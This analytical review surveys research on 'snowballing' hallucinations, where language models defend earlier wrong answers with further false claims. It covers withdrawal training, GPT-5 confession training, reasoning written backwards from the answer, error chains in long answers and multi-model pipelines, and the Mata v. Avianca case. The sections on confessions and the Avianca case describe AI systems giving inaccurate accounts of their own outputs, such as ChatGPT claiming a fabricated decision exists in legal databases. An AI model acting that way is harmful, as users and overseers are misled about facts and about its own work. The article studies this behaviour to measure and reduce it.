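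If such a reward depends only on the final answer, a false claim in the explanation has no effect on it, as the unconvincing arguments in Wen and colleagues' correctness run illustrate. The reward can reduce the number of wrong answers, but it doesn't directly affect how the model defends those that remain. Developers also can't use it where software can't check the answer, as with most advice or criticism.

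### Training models to withdraw answers

Yang and Jia studied whether models withdraw answers they can recognise as wrong. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected the models' wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. In a separate session, they asked where Clinton was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it.

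This is close to the separate-question test, except that the model rejects its first answer instead of a claim made to support it. The design also avoids a weakness of the original snowballing study, because a question like "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" can't be answered correctly just by saying "no".

The researchers then put each answer back after its question, as the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 25.8% of its wrong answers on these questions and 14.8% on a second set, which asked for the child of a named parent. Qwen2.5 7B withdrew 11.2% and 2.9%, and Olmo 2 7B withdrew 13.2% and 1.5%. Even Llama, which withdrew the most, usually kept an answer that it would have rejected in a new session.

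Llama left many of these answers undefended, ending its sentence or reply immediately after 74% of those in the first set. Adding the word "is", so that it had to continue, raised the withdrawal rate in that set from 25.8% to 57.4% but made no real difference in the second. Some failures to withdraw an answer therefore happen just because the model tends to stop writing, as in Tsui's experiments with "Wait".

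A model might keep such an answer because it internally represents the answer as wrong but writes as if it were right, or because it represents the answer as right while writing it. The approval hypothesis fits the first explanation more naturally, because training would be teaching the model to conceal that it represents the answer as wrong. To distinguish between the two explanations, Yang and Jia trained probes on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated trivia questions. When applied to the models' own answers, the probes predicted whether a model would withdraw an answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The models tended to keep the answers that the probes classified as true, which supports the second explanation.

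This internal reading appears to affect what the model does. When the researchers steered the activations towards "incorrect" at the last token of the answer, the models withdrew more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. Steering towards "correct" almost eliminated withdrawals. This fits the theory that a model treats its own guess as evidence, but it doesn't rule out a role for approval training. All three were finished chat models, and that training could have changed the internal reading.

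Yang and Jia then trained the models to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". The next table gives the results for Llama on new questions of the same two kinds. The last column is an estimate from the published figures that assumes half of the test answers were wrong.

| Questions | Training | Wrong answers withdrawn | Correct answers withdrawn (estimate) |
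|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth and profession | Before | 25.8% | 3% |
| Place of birth and profession | After | 84.5% | 24% |
| Child of a named parent | Before | 14.8% | 4% |
| Child of a named parent | After | 90.3% | 10% |

The gains are large, but on the first set the model also came to reject about a quarter of its correct answers. The probes suggest that it learned more than a new phrase, because its internal representation of whether an answer was correct matched the facts more closely after training. The researchers got a similar result without any training by using a separate probe to classify each answer and steering the model only when the probe classified the answer as wrong. Llama then withdrew 74% of its wrong answers on the first set, and 81% of the answers it withdrew were wrong.

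Yang and Jia trained and tested on the same kinds of question, so it is unclear whether the habit of withdrawing wrong answers would carry over to others, such as questions about prime numbers. A small test on school maths is mildly encouraging. When Llama made a mistake partway through a solution, steering it at that token led to the correct final answer in 20% of cases. This part of the work also counted only withdrawals. Training that stops a model from endorsing a wrong answer should remove its reason to defend that answer, but nobody counted the false claims made in defence.

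### Rewarding an honest report separately

If admitting a mistake lowers the score for an answer, developers can score the admission separately. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5 in 2025. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the model spent 25% of its training doing tasks and then reporting whether it had broken OpenAI's policy for its behaviour. A second language model judged each report, and GPT-5 earned a reward for an accurate one even if it had broken the policy.

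OpenAI then tested the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as questions about obscure facts that invite hallucination and problems with no honest solution. The trained model was much more likely to confess than the ordinary GPT-5. The newsletter gives no rates, so we can't tell from it how large the improvement was or how many confessions were false.

A report of this kind comes after the answer and its explanation, so it would not prevent snowballing, but it could warn the user or let software trigger a new attempt. How well that works depends on why the model defended the error. A model that recognises its claim as false would lose nothing by admitting it. But according to the ML Safety Newsletter, all the observed failures to report a violation happened because the model was confused. If Yang and Jia are right, snowballing is also a kind of confusion, since the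 model represents its wrong answer as correct while it writes. It could then sincerely report that it had done nothing wrong.

The report's position adds to this problem, because GPT-5 writes it with the answer and explanation still in context, whereas a model in the separate-question test replies without them. An experimenter could measure the difference by asking for a report on the same claim with and without that context.

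### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Some training may have the opposite effect. Developers often have questions with good answers but no record of the reasoning, so they show a model both and ask it to write the steps in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, point out that this creates a mismatch. The model writing the training examples can see the answer, so it draws its reasoning from P(R | Q, A), but the model trained on them will have to reason from the question alone, P(R | Q).

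Reasoning written when the answer is already known tends to be direct and confident, with little exploration. Peng and colleagues argue that a model trained on such reasoning learns to write as if it already knew the answer, and then fails when it doesn't. The concern for snowballing is that such a model would start from a guess and justify it just as confidently. If every example in the data leads to a correct answer, the model doesn't learn what to do when the steps don't support the answer.

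To measure how much the answer steers the writing, Peng and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty about each token with and without the answer in view:

A_traj = (1/|R|) × Σ_t [H(r_t | Q, r_<t) − H(r_t | Q, A, r_<t)]

Here r_t is token t of the reasoning, r_<t is the tokens before it, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. For example, if the model's uncertainty averages 1.5 bits per token without the answer and 1.1 bits with it, the score is 0.4. A score near zero means the model would have written much the same reasoning without seeing the answer.

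As a remedy, Peng and colleagues tried telling the writing model not to reveal the answer until the end, using questions from Chatbot Arena. The reasoning contained fewer words from the answer, so a check for leaked words alone would have suggested that the data had improved, but by this measure the reasoning depended on the answer more. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid mentioning it. Models trained on this reasoning also did worse on benchmarks.

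Their alternative has two stages. The writing model first produces an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", with labels such as planning, inference and backtracking. It then uses the outline to write the full reasoning. The model can still see the answer, but the outline gives it something else to follow, and its reasoning depended less on the answer. A version that trained models on such outlines and reasoning scored up to 10 points higher than the instruction to hide the answer.

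Peng and colleagues measured benchmark scores and did not test whether the trained models defend wrong answers. One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same questions and answers, one with reasoning written from the question alone and the other with reasoning written backwards from the answer. The experimenter would then plant the same wrong answers in both copies and compare how often each supports them with claims that it rejects in a new session.

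## Long answers, conversations and systems in use

A yes/no question gives a model one early answer to defend, but a biography or a report contains many claims, and an error in any of them could lead to more errors. In a conversation, the first error can also come from the user, and when several models work in sequence, it can come from an earlier model. Snowballing is harder to identify in these settings because experimenters can rarely change one early answer and keep everything else the same.

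### How often one false claim follows another

For a single-author preprint, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had models of several sizes from the open Qwen3 family write free-form answers to prompts on 401 topics, with thinking modes off. A Claude model split each answer into individual factual claims, searched the web for evidence and labelled each claim supported or unsupported. The main measure is a ratio:

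relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

If unsupported claims had no tendency to follow one another, the ratio would be 1. But a model that knows nothing about a topic gets nearly every claim wrong, so its false claims follow one another even if none of them leads to the next. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti also calculated the ratio for only mixed answers, which have at least one supported and one unsupported claim. This lowered the ratio from 2.85 to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so differences between topics explain much of the original figure. The table gives the results for mixed answers.

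| Model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported one | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

From 1.7B upwards, the difference hardly changes. The ratio keeps rising because larger models make fewer unsupported claims after a supported one, which shrinks the denominator. In a smaller test on 32 prompts, where the models always chose the most likely next token, the ratio stayed above 1 for every model, so random sampling doesn't explain the pattern. However, the ratio peaked at 2.14 for the 4B model and was lower for the 8B and 14B models.

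Mixed answers can still differ greatly in difficulty. If a model gets 20% of its claims wrong in half of these answers and 60% wrong in the other half, and no claim influences any other, the next claim will be false 50% of the time after a false claim and 33% of the time after a true one. This gives a ratio of 1.5 without any snowballing, about the same as Chakrabarti found for the 4B model. The design in *From Architecture to Output* avoids this problem by replacing the first wrong fact with the correct one and letting the model continue.

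Chakrabarti also did not ask the models about their claims in new sessions, so some of the follow-on claims may come from ordinary gaps in knowledge.

### Whether bigger models are less reliable

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. This rests on a measure called degradation, the relative rise in unsupported claims over the course of an answer:

degradation = (rate at the end − rate at the start) / rate at the start

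On FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, degradation was 5.8% for the 1.7B model and 229.6% for the 32B model. But 90.1% of the 1.7B model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its degradation could not have exceeded 11% even if every claim at the end had been unsupported.

The next table shows the percentage of unsupported claims at the start and end of an answer. The end figures are calculated from the published starting rates and degradation. LongFact++ covers a wide range of topics, and WildHallucinations has questions about people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots.

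| Model | FActScore | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97 → 99 | 63 → 72 | 89 → 92 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90 → 95 | 38 → 57 | 66 → 88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67 → 92 | 27 → 49 | 59 → 82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 → 69 | 21 → 42 | 50 → 87 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 → 36 | 19 → 34 | 54 → 70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 → 45 | 11 → 28 | 45 → 85 |

On all three tests, the largest model makes fewer false claims at the end of its answers than the smallest. On LongFact++, every increase in size improves both the start and the end. On the other two tests, the 32B model finishes worse than the 14B model, although the margins of error are wide. On WildHallucinations, the 32B model starts 21 points better than the 1.7B model but finishes only about 3 points better. A user who finds the opening of a long answer accurate could therefore trust the rest too much.

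The statistical model behind these figures also measures the decline in log-odds, which allow a fairer comparison because they have no upper limit. On LongFact++, the decline is 0.40 for the smallest model, 0.75 for the 1.7B model and 1.00 for the 4B model. For the three larger models, it is 0.98, 0.81 and 1.14. The smallest models decline less on this scale, but there is no clear trend from 4B upwards.

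Accuracy may also decline over a long answer because the later facts are more obscure, rather than because of earlier errors. People usually put the best-known facts about a subject first, and a model may have learned to do the same. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking for the later facts in new sessions. If the model still gets them wrong, its earlier text did not cause the errors.

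### An intervention guided by a stronger model

Chakrabarti then tried to prevent false claims by altering the probabilities of a few tokens. A larger model from the same family runs alongside the one writing the answer. For each possible next token x, the researcher compares the probability p_M that the writing model gives it with the probability p_O from the larger model:

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

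For example, if the writing model gives a name a probability of 0.4 and the larger model gives it 0.1, δ is about 1.4. If they agree, δ is zero. The average of δ measures how much the models disagree overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much that disagreement varies across the tokens the writing model might choose.

The intervention begins when the larger model strongly favours a token to which the writing model gave an unusually low probability. It then makes tokens with an unusually high or low δ less likely, without changing δ's average. In principle, this reduces the variance of δ without simply moving the writing model closer to the larger one.

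In six models from three families, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74%. For Qwen3-14B it fell from 21.9% to 8.8%, and for Llama 3.2 3B from 45.7% to 11.9%. The answers stayed almost the same length and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the improvement was not just the result of shorter answers or fewer claims.

These reductions are a best case because Chakrabarti selected the most successful setting for each model after seeing the results. Using the method also requires running a stronger model. The intervention continues throughout the answer and can prevent each later false claim directly, so we can't tell from the drop how many of those claims the first error had caused.

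A second version is closer to a test of snowballing. It leaves a false claim in place and alters the probabilities only between that claim and the next, in cases where the next claim was originally false too. Depending on the model and setting, this prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But resampling can change the next claim even without an intervention. In mixed answers, Qwen3-8B followed a false claim with a supported one about half the time, whereas the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of its second false claims. Chakrabarti limited this problem by using the same random numbers with and without the intervention, but changing one token can still change the text after it. A control that regenerated the text from the same point with unaltered probabilities would show how much the intervention added.

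### Why an uncertainty detector can miss follow-on claims

A common way to detect hallucinations is to have a model answer the same prompt several times and measure how much the answers disagree in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. Chakrabarti compared each unsupported claim with 25 answers to the same prompt, using a smaller language model to classify each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The more evenly the answers divide among these groups, the higher the entropy and the more suspicious the claim.

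The entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.255 for first claims and 0.167 for follow-on claims. Follow-on claims were also almost four times as common, with 10,900 against 2,858 first claims across four models. A developer who set an entropy threshold to catch first errors would therefore miss a larger share of the errors that follow.

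The score can be low even when the model is not confident. If a claim describes an invented detail that none of the 25 answers mentions, every answer falls into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all 25 agreed with the claim. Details that elaborate on an earlier invention are especially likely to be missing from all the answers.

The 25 answers also start from the original prompt and do not contain the earlier false claim, so counting how many of them *contradict* a follow-on claim would be close to a separate-question test. Chakrabarti reports only the combined score, so we can't tell how often the answers contradicted a follow-on claim.

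The jump in a model's uncertainty about its next token at the start of the first unsupported claim faded even faster, falling by half within one token. The variance in the model's disagreement with the larger model took about three to five tokens to fall by half, which is still short compared with the roughly 30 to 40 tokens between claims in the intervention experiment. The variance then settled at or slightly above its earlier level, so it is a weak candidate for carrying an error from one claim to the next.

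### A false premise in a conversation

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, tested 11 models on 2,000 conversations about pictures. Each conversation has six turns:

1. A simulated user asks about something visible in the picture.
2. The user asks for a further detail, such as a colour or a position.
3. The user asks a question that assumes something false, for example why an object that is not there is running.
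4. The user refers back to the false detail with a word such as "it".
5. The user asks the model to draw a conclusion from it.
6. The user asks the model to look closely at the picture again.

GPT-5 compared each reply with a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of correct replies for six of the models.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
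| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |

Eight of the 11 models were right less than 18% of the time at turn 5. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the false premise more than half the time when it first appeared, but usually failed once the user treated it as settled. GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 did not collapse in this way, so the decline is not inevitable.

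All 11 models improved at turn 6. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models still had the information in the picture, but that the false text had come to outweigh it. The improvement shows that the models could still use the picture, but not that the conversation had stopped them from doing so, because the question at turn 6 is different and includes a hint that there was a mistake, much like "Wait" in Tsui's experiments. The questions also vary in difficulty, as the large drop at turn 2 suggests.

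A model's correct answers tended to occur in the same conversations. GPT-5 answered turns 3 to 5 all correctly in 23.3% of conversations, compared with about 12% if its answers had been independent and equally accurate. Rejecting the premise at turn 3 may have helped GPT-5 reject it later, or some pictures may have been easier than others.

The first clear error comes from the user, so accepting it at turn 3 is sycophantic agreement, not snowballing. At turns 4 and 5, a model could be defending a claim it had accepted earlier. But the benchmark includes a scripted correct reply and a scripted false reply for every turn, and Jiang and colleagues do not specify whether the models saw those replies or their own. The results therefore can't establish how often the models defended their own earlier claims.

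Jiang and colleagues also tried a remedy that strengthens the influence of the picture and blends the model's usual predictions with predictions made without the earlier conversation. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at turn 5 from 3.15% to only 3.50%. The gain may be small because the turn-5 question itself repeats the false detail ("Since it is red…"), so ignoring the earlier conversation does not remove the error.

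In *MedBench v5*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study errors that the model itself may introduce. They remove important evidence, such as laboratory results, from a patient's case and record whether the model asks for it or invents something to fill the gap. They then track each unsupported claim through the conversation to see whether it spreads to later reasoning and is used as evidence for the final diagnosis. In other conditions, they add a contradictory statement or hold back the evidence until a later turn.

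These changes mainly made the models worse at noticing contradictions, revising a diagnosis and correcting themselves. The evidence given for the final diagnosis could still look sound, so a doctor who read only the conclusion might not notice the problem. However, an invented laboratory result that leads to a wrong diagnosis is not itself a snowballed claim, because it doesn't defend an earlier error.

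### Errors passed from one model to another

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) also use the image of a snowball, but for a different process. They give four copies of GPT-4o-mini different instructions. A "researcher" extracts figures from company filings, an "analyst" calculates changes and ratios, a "writer" turns these into a report, and a "reviewer" checks the report for consistency. Each copy after the researcher receives only the previous one's text, so the reviewer can't see the filings.

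In their illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer then approves a report that contains two wrong numbers and an explanation for an increase that may not have happened.

To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions. They then asked GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, to flag suspicious claims at each stage. It detected 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's.

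Some of this decline may be harmless, because the percentages use all 346 errors at every stage, so an error that the writer left out would count as undetected. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report. Singh and Pawar would need to report the detection rate among the errors still present at each stage to show how much harder those had become to spot.

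The later models in this experiment receive the false number from outside and have no filings to check it against, so none of them is defending its own claim. The explanation about supply chains supports an earlier error, as a snowballed claim does, but the writer may not have known anything that contradicted the error. Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma's bias towards an earlier answer disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. A tendency to accept the input as true is therefore enough to explain how these errors spread.

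In the same experiment with Gemini, a program compared the figures with reference values, either once at the end or after each model had finished. With one check at the end, 58.4% of the errors remained, barely fewer than with no check. With a check after each model, 16.2% remained. Timing explains only part of this difference, because no later model could correct an error flagged at the end.

The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. In about a third of the cases where a check caught a false number, the number disappeared but the next model did not use the correct one. The program had reference values to compare with, which someone using such a system for new research might not have.

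### Documented cases

Individual cases can show what these errors look like in use, but not how common they are, because people are more likely to publish striking examples. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Roberto Mata sued an airline over an alleged injury on a flight. His lawyers filed a document citing several nonexistent court decisions, which one of the lawyers had obtained from ChatGPT.

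One of the invented decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to show him the court's opinion, and its reply began with "Certainly!" The lawyers later gave the court a text purportedly written by three federal appeal judges. The law firm Proskauer quotes the judge hearing the lawyers' case as calling the text's legal analysis "gibberish". When asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

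In June 2023 the court sanctioned the lawyers. Its order, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), lists six fake opinions and requires the lawyers to write to every judge falsely named as the author of one.

ChatGPT's reply about the databases is a false claim that supports an earlier one, so this looks like snowballing. But nobody seems to have asked the same version of ChatGPT the same question in a new session, where it might also have said the decision was real. The lawyers could have checked whether the decision existed by searching Westlaw or LexisNexis.

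In the second case, researchers tested a question-answering system on scientific papers they had written themselves. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about "BVI noise". BVI stands for "blade vortex interaction", which occurs when a rotor blade passes through swirling air left by another blade. The system, which used the older open model Mixtral-8x7B, expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and then discussed the wrong type of sound source.

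The model gave a wrong expansion first and a wrong explanation after it, which fits snowballing. The expansion doesn't match the last letter of the acronym, so the model might have rejected it if asked about it separately. However, Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not test this, and the model might have named the wrong type of sound source even with the right expansion.

Their study also shows how easily readers can miss such errors. Ten other experts evaluated the system's answers about their own papers. Only one noticed invented citation details without prompting, and that was because the system had got the expert's name wrong. At least five found such errors after the researchers gave them a list of specific things to check.
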